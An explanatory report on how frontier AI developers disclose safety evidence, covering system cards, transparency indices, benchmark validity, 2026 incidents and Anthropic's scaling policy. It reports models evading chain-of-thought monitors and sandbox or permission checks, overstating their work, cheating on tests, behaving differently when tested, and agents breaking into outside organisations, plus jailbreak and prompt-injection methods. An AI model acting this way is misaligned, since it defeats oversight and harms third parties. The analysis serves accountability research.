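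| Model | Released | System card or similar | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, US) | 3 September 2026 | Same day | Critical for cyberattacks | Gray Swan, on malicious instructions hidden in content |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, US) | 23 April 2026 | Same day | High for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks; below High for AI self-improvement | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, British and US government institutes |
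| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, US) | April 2026 | Same day | Below the thresholds for novel biological weapons and automated AI research | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Muse Spark (Meta, US) | 8 April 2026 | By 3 June 2026 | High for biology and chemistry without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind, US and UK) | February 2026 | Same month | Below every threshold, but past the early-warning level for cyberattacks | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
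| Grok 4.1 (xAI, US) | 17 November 2025 | Same day | Scores on biology, chemistry, hacking and deception, but no risk level | None named |
| DeepSeek V4 (China) | April 2026 | None found | None | None named |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, China) | February 2026 | Technical report, same month | None, apart from a hacking score offered as a measure of skill | None, according to the company |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | December 2025 | None found | None | None named |

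Each company sets its own thresholds, so "high" does not mean the same thing at OpenAI and Meta. The institute also found no dangerous-capability results for Qwen 3.5 Max, the leading model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. Chinese developers must file information about their algorithms and security assessments with the authorities, so they may tell their government more than they tell the public. But those filings may not cover the most extreme risks, which no binding national rule in China explicitly covers.

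The American cards contain some bad news. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI says in its card that Astra puts less incriminating information into this reasoning than the previous model, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes similar admissions from OpenAI's card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. That model was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, and it more often left known obstacles out of reports on its own work. It was the first model OpenAI had released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

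### Late cards and hurried tests

Developers were less punctual with model cards in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow at general availability, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its card on 20 August. Between those dates, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and an adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but had not published the results.

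OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if a stronger model with a published system card is already on sale, since the weaker model probably adds little danger. But OpenAI decides which models count as frontier or experimental, so it can exempt a model when publishing a card would be inconvenient.

All three companies have since published cards at or near release, with some gaps. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, for test details. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did not assign the model a risk level. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026, its card covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

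A card can also come out on time because the company rushed the tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, because software can run thousands of test questions overnight but cannot do much to speed up an expert's search for unexpected dangers.

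OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. These figures don't include the shortest test or the time the companies' own staff spent testing, which would show more clearly whether testing had become hurried.

Developers may also correct a card after readers have relied on it. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added warnings about how far readers could trust its tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It also removed a graph comparing models, which it said was confusing. Later that month it corrected Astra's scores on a medical test that it had run with the wrong settings. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card. Without such a list, few readers would notice that the evidence had changed.

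### Three attempts to keep score

The longest-running measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each specific piece of information a company published, such as its main sources of training data. The indicators cover the whole business, and 34 of them concern the data and computing used to build a model, so a company can score well without revealing much about dangerous abilities.

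| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The average transparency score rose sharply in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, partly because the method changed each time. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators and accounted for much of the rise. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers then made several indicators harder to satisfy, and the share of companies that agreed to send reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

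Part of the fall still seems real. Of the nine companies in both of the last two editions, seven scored lower in 2025, including OpenAI (down 14 points), Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37). Some stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported the computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies that write their own reports for the index score considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect the effort of taking part. One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had finalized all the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed his work.

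The AI Safety Index grades safety practices as well as disclosure. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts grade each company from A to F in the areas they know. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades for each area and then averages the areas. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, and Meta scored 1.32, a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

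Every company's grade for sharing information was at least as high as its overall grade. Anthropic received a B+ for it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. In the experts' opinion, the leading companies are better at telling people about their safety practices than at the practices themselves. But the institute cannot check what companies say and has to assume that official reports are true, so a company that overstated its safeguards would receive a better grade.

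The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with such efforts. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could publish all its test results and still lose credit on both. Mistral told Axios that the index also penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low grades, but the company could still publish tests of what its models can do before customers change them.

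A third index covers AI agents, such as products that fill in forms or buy tickets for their users. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes this AI Agent Index. Its researchers looked for public information on 30 leading agents up to the end of 2025 and corresponded with the developers. They found system cards written for just four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and none from outside testing for 23. They could not find 64 per cent of the safety information they looked for on agents that browse the web, compared with 43 per cent for chat products.

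Most of these agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the underlying model may have a detailed card even if the agent does not. The model's card is a poor substitute because an agent can do harm that a chatbot cannot, such as emailing someone's private files when a hostile web page tricks it. The researchers chose prominent products from developers worth more than $1 billion, so their figures may not apply to smaller companies. They also checked only whether information existed and did not assess the quality of the tests.

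### What developers seldom publish

A developer's staff may use a model long before its system card comes out. They may also give it more sensitive work than any customer does, such as writing the company's own software or preparing data to train the next model. A fault in the model could then spread to later ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what internally used models can do, which tasks they perform, how long they run without human direction, what safeguards apply and roughly how many employees have access.

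Developers have begun to publish some information about how they use their models internally. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the monitoring it requires for internal use and says that it restricted the model at first, but that section doesn't give dates or the number of users. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff were using the model widely before outsiders finished their safety tests. The institute records that outsiders finished testing Meta's Muse Spark before Meta's staff were using it widely.

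The gap would grow if developers kept their strongest models for themselves, because a company that publishes a card only when it releases a model would publish nothing about its most dangerous ones. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, some of which hid their reasoning or got around safety restrictions. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), which summarises the Axios report, both companies were discussing whether to limit such models to internal use or to particular purposes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei, in an essay on 30 November, called for stronger risk-assessment requirements that also cover models used internally.

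The public also rarely learns of failed safeguards and near misses. The AI Agent Index found published security incidents or concerns for only five of its 30 agents. Even when a developer admits that testers broke a safeguard, it may be hard to learn whether the repair worked. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protection against cyber misuse and that outside testers it had organised confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the AI Security Institute could not verify the final version.

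Developers usually publish scores without enough detail for anyone to repeat the test, according to Wan and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described at least some of their elicitation, such as the tools they gave the model or the number of attempts it had. xAI described much less, and the other four companies described none. None of the nine reported a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helped people with a dangerous task, although Anthropic had run such trials on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

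A company may disclose an incident late because it hid the incident, was still investigating it or had failed to notice it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI said it worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it published a full technical report in late August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests going back to April. Readers could more easily tell the reason for a delay if every report said when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it warned the victims. OpenAI provided some of this information for a later incident. According to unwire.hk, it said in November that an internal model had broken through its network restrictions and that it had paused training and testing of its strongest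 models from 20 September to 1 October.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Some secrecy protects the public, because attackers, or the model itself, could use the details of a safeguard to get past it. Developers also have to keep some test questions secret. If the questions and answers appear online, later models may learn them in training and score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

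Developers keep other information secret mainly to protect their business. Knowing a model's size, its data sources or the amount of computing used to develop it could help a rival, as could early news of an unreleased product. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may fear bad publicity or a regulator's attention if they disclose that a model works for long periods without supervision.

Developers often have both commercial and safety reasons for withholding the same fact. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety for leaving out the model's size, data and training methods. Charnock and colleagues give an example in which the two reasons are harder to separate. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same, so publishing this commercial secret could speed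 up the AI race.

An outsider can often judge a company's reason for withholding information by checking whether it applies to everything the company withheld. The danger of publishing a successful attack does not explain why a company omits how many attacks it tried or when it tried them. Nor does the need to keep test questions secret explain why, as Wan and colleagues found, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A developer with 1,000 test questions could publish 100 chosen at random and keep the rest secret, so that experts could judge whether the questions were realistic. If a later model scored 95 per cent on the published questions and 60 per cent on the secret ones, it had probably seen the published ones in training.

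Readers can also check whether a company is equally secretive about good news. If it publishes exact scores for an agent's skill but says that its safety results are too sensitive to publish, readers have reason to doubt that explanation. Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, found that developers shared much more about what their agents could do than about safety, and called this "a weaker form of safety washing".

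Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could show sensitive details in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator, and publish some information after a short delay. These compromises can also test a company's sincerity, because a company worried only about misuse should usually accept at least one. If it refuses both, its reason is more likely to be commercial, though it may also doubt that the outsider can keep a secret. Its claims can also be compared with what rivals publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both its models' standing instructions and a description of how the models should behave. A rival that called publishing these too dangerous would have to explain why Anthropic can publish them.

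### Does competition explain the pattern?

Companies with the same rivals disclose different amounts, which suggests that competition is not the main influence on disclosure. Anthropic and xAI both sell general-purpose models from the United States, but the experts gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and xAI a D. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry.

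The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the companies would differ by the same amount if competition had taken 15 points off every score. The researchers also found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored near the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one, which is an incentive large developers share.

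The kind of information developers publish matters more than the total amount. In 2025, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design, which rivals could use. Over much the same period, the largest American developers published more results about dangerous abilities, which are less useful to rivals. One would expect this pattern if competition mostly suppressed disclosures that help competitors, though pressure from governments could also have produced the growth in safety results.

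A company's size explains little about how open it is. IBM, with a score of 95, and the much smaller AI21 Labs, with 66, were among the three most open companies in the transparency index. Both sell mainly to businesses, as does the third, Writer, and business customers may demand more documentation. None of the three is competing to build the most capable model, so they may also have fewer secrets to protect. That would fit the view that competition at the frontier reduces openness.

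The effect of law is still hard to isolate. Mistral is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places, and it came last in the AI Safety Index. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher for transparency than those that did not, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. However, the Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

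Changes within individual companies give some support to the cultural explanation. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the latest AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed framework, and the experts noticed a change in its attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the institute's survey. Both companies faced much the same competitors and American laws during those months. Two cases cannot settle the question, especially as Meta had lost half its score in the transparency index only months earlier.

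## Whether the published evidence supports the claims

Even a timely, detailed system card can contain a claim that its evidence does not support. A reader can check a claim by following it from the tests to the release decision and separating what the company observed from what it judged. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 claims that Mythos 5.1 remains below the company's threshold for automated AI research.

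### One claim from test to release

Either of two conditions would meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. For this, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The company wrote this demanding definition itself. For example, a model that could replace half the research staff would not meet the first condition.

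Anthropic used to rely partly on automated research tasks. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them, so it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. This is reasonable, because a test that a model passes cannot show that the model lacks an ability, but it leaves Anthropic with less evidence about what the model cannot do. One remaining test, CoBench, gives a model Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date. The model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. That threshold is a judgement, since nobody has yet seen how such a model scores.

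Anthropic also had to judge whether CoBench had drawn out Mythos 5.1's full ability. The model scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have cut its investigations short, but doubts that this changed the score much. Rerunning the test with instructions to keep investigating could have shown whether it did.

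Anthropic also compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, Opus 5 161 and Mythos 5 159, with wide margins of error. All three scores are above the trend from before Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump in April followed by progress at the old rate. A permanent increase in the rate of progress would count towards the threshold, but five months of results are limited evidence for distinguishing it from a single jump.

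Anthropic gives most weight to the experience of employees who used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work. The model did not seem close to replacing them, and it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored instructions. The card gives no individual examples, and Anthropic removed many of its measures of research speed from the public version of its risk report, so outsiders have less access to this evidence than to the rest.

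METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days. It ran three tests and studied information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic accurately describes these findings as consistent with its own, but METR said it was not trying to verify whether the model met any particular threshold.

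Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 but acknowledged that it was less confident in this kind of assessment than it had been in earlier reports. The published evidence makes it quite believable that the model cannot replace an entire research staff. It gives weaker support to the claim that AI has not dramatically sped up Anthropic's research, because many of the relevant measures are secret and, as the company admits, slow to reflect recent changes.

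In biology, Anthropic gave its own judgement more weight than some impressive scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.22. In a planning exercise, graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of other biologists when both had the model's help. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Reviewers had found that it rarely produced new ideas and that it made mistakes only an expert would catch. These may be real limits, and no expert gave it the top rating. But two chemistry experts compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist while a third scored it zero, so the conclusion could depend heavily on who is on the panel.

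### What a clean test can prove

The limits given earlier for 300 and 3,000 refused requests come from a short calculation. If a model fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If people make a million similar requests a day, the 1 per cent bound for 300 runs without a failure is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 10,000 failures a day. Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

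According to Anthropic, its monitoring of internal use detected Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses. At a million responses a day, that could still mean almost 100 cases a day. The rate also includes only detected cases, so if the monitoring misses half of all cases, the true rate is twice as high.

Test runs are often less independent than they seem. If the 300 prompts are 30 situations, each worded in ten ways, and the model always treats the ten versions alike, the testers have only 30 independent results. The upper bound then rises to about 9.5 per cent, or 95,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test. An attacker who finds one wording that works can use it every time, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against him.

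### When real use differs from the test

Most safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are simpler than real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the benchmarks it surveyed (68 per cent) relied on exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Users often continue a conversation for hours, and an agent may act on a company's files without anyone reading each step.

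Rewording the requests in a safety test can change the result. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a set of hazardous requests, first in plain wording and then rewritten with known techniques for getting past safeguards. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11 to 19 per cent. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests, perhaps because they detected the techniques or failed to interpret the new wording. The automated graders also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, so grading errors may account for some of the measured differences.

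A model's safety results also depend on the product built around it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It handled such requests better on the claude.ai website, where the company adds safety instructions to each conversation. The website's results may not apply to products that other businesses build without those instructions.

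Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes all 300 tests, but recognises 240 of them and behaves well in those because it knows it is being watched. Only the other 60 show how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 to about 5 per cent. If it recognises every test, a perfect score is no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. But a model may also behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, so testers need to find out whether recognition changes its behaviour.

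### Three scores for one model

A test can also produce very different results depending on how testers score it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours means a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not mean the model can run for ten hours.

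GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
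| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it did not show, and discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

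A company could quote 270 hours from the test to impress customers or 11.3 hours from the same test to reassure a regulator. METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion may be right, but the time-horizon test provided little evidence for it.

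METR found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported other misbehaviour by the model, which suggested to METR that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, a better behaviour score is reassuring only if testers can rule out that the model has become better at hiding misbehaviour.

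### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A company can also report a real improvement on a safety benchmark that mostly measures general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how common such benchmarks are.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent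 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark (a higher score is safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
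| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so ETHICS was more closely correlated with capability than many of those tests were with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any extra safety work.

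The choice of measure can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. Across language models, it had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone. Ren and colleagues also criticised Google DeepMind for presenting part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure. That part had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, and the benchmark's designers had meant it as a comparison for the questions that do test bias.

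An improvement can be useful even when the correlation is high. Patients benefit if a model repeats fewer medical myths, whatever the reason. But the improvement is not evidence of extra safety work, and it may come with more knowledge that is useful for weapons. Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may differ for newer ones.

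Later studies also found that safety benchmarks often disagree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents, and each ranked them differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. A model that tries and fails can therefore look as safe as one that refuses. On R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, the same model wrongly labelled 96 per cent of the harmless records as unsafe.

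The headline score on R-Judge barely penalises models for labelling safe cases unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable results. Whether R-Judge scores correlated with models' general knowledge also depended on how Wang and colleagues calculated the scores. Their results also show that small samples can mislead, because an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks among seven models disappeared when they tested 18.

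*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those claiming to test the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but those claiming to test the same aspect of safety did not. The paper does not treat this as proof of poor design, since one safety label may cover several traits. If it does, an average score can hide how much a model varies across those traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that HELM Safety, a widely used evaluation, combines five benchmarks into one number that people commonly read as a model's safety. A developer that calls a model its safest yet should therefore name the danger it tested for.

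### Critics of the evaluation reports

For *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could trace each conclusion to the evidence. He praised Meta for distinguishing between Muse Spark's dangerous abilities before safeguards and the risk that remained after them. He also approved of Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because the company could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold.

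Samadi was more critical of summaries that leave out the reasoning. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk overall because of its score for persuasion, but a reader may remember the rating and forget the tests and thresholds behind it. Google DeepMind stated in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had reached none of the company's critical levels. Readers need a separate report to learn what those levels are. He judged how well companies explain their conclusions, so a company could do well in his analysis and still have run poor tests.

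A more serious charge is that the tests no longer support reliable decisions. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic supports part of this criticism in its later card for Mythos 5.1, where it says that models have outgrown its most concrete research tests and that it is less confident than before. It has responded by relying more on expert reviewers and its own staff. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against using benchmark results alone to judge safety, so moving beyond them is sensible. But expert opinions are harder to repeat than a benchmark, and outsiders can't question employees' opinions as easily.

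### What the 2026 incidents revealed

When developers test a model's hacking ability, they assume it can attack only the practice targets they give it. That assumption turned out to be wrong at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

In its June post, METR cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as one reason for reassurance. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company did not immediately realise that its agents were responsible. The attack does not prove METR wrong, because METR had praised the monitoring of models that staff were using, not the isolation of tests, but it does show that good monitoring in one part of a company is weak evidence about safeguards in another. The stronger barriers that OpenAI described in November replaced protections that had failed in July and again in September.

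Anthropic had to revise a published assessment of alignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk" and had found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. In August it raised its assessment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower grade. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.1 in September. Because Anthropic gives these grades in words rather than probabilities, readers cannot tell how much its estimate of the risk changed.

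Another, smaller failure of isolation occurred during testing of Mythos 5.1. An outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic reported the incident in the system card and rated it low in severity.

A claim can also stay the same while its basis changes. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In a test of whether models could complete hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 per cent of the time. Against a stronger monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 per cent of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9 per cent with it on. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker, because its oversight had improved too. That is a reasonable argument about whether staff would catch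 the model, but it no longer shows that the model lacks the ability to hide what it does.

### Error, optimism and deception

A false or unsupported safety claim may be a mistake, an overconfident reading of the evidence or a lie. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic at first mistakenly said it had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, when it had also used public test questions. It corrected the statement and explained that the reported scores came from a separate set of questions that it had not used in training. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts that named the wrong version of the model. Open corrections like these suggest error, though a company might also correct a deliberate falsehood that it expected others to discover.

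Optimism is harder to identify because every statement in the argument may be true. A company that sees no failures in 300 tests and calls its model safe has drawn too strong a conclusion, even if it believes it. The "very low" rating for Fable 5 may have been optimistic in this way, since it relied on an understanding of the models' behaviour that the incident disclosures made less certain. To call the rating deceptive, a critic would need to show that Anthropic knew on 24 July about facts that undermined it, and the dates of the incidents alone do not show this.

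Errors that mostly make a product look better can be a sign of bias. If each error were equally likely to make the product look better or worse, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that at least nine out of ten would make it look better. But such a pattern would not prove that anyone lied. Staff may check a surprisingly bad result three times and accept a good one immediately, which would leave more of the favourable errors in the published results.

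Showing that a safety claim had a commercial motive requires separate evidence, because every developer benefits from looking safe, including those whose claims are true. Internal messages in which managers asked staff to drop a bad result before a launch would be much stronger evidence than that benefit alone. So would a record showing that a company moved a threshold to protect sales after learning that its model had crossed it.

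## Whether commitments hold when rivals do not share them

AI developers can easily keep promises about their future conduct until doing so means holding back a product while rivals sell theirs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest record of what happens under that pressure. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

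In the first version, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and higher levels required stricter protection against theft and misuse. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

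Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI paper by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), describes how Anthropic widened this exception considerably in October 2024. Anthropic now said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically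 dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was unconditional.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, among other things, regardless of what its rivals did. Stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, became industry-wide recommendations. In the July 2026 version, the company says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

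An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here is one that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
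| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

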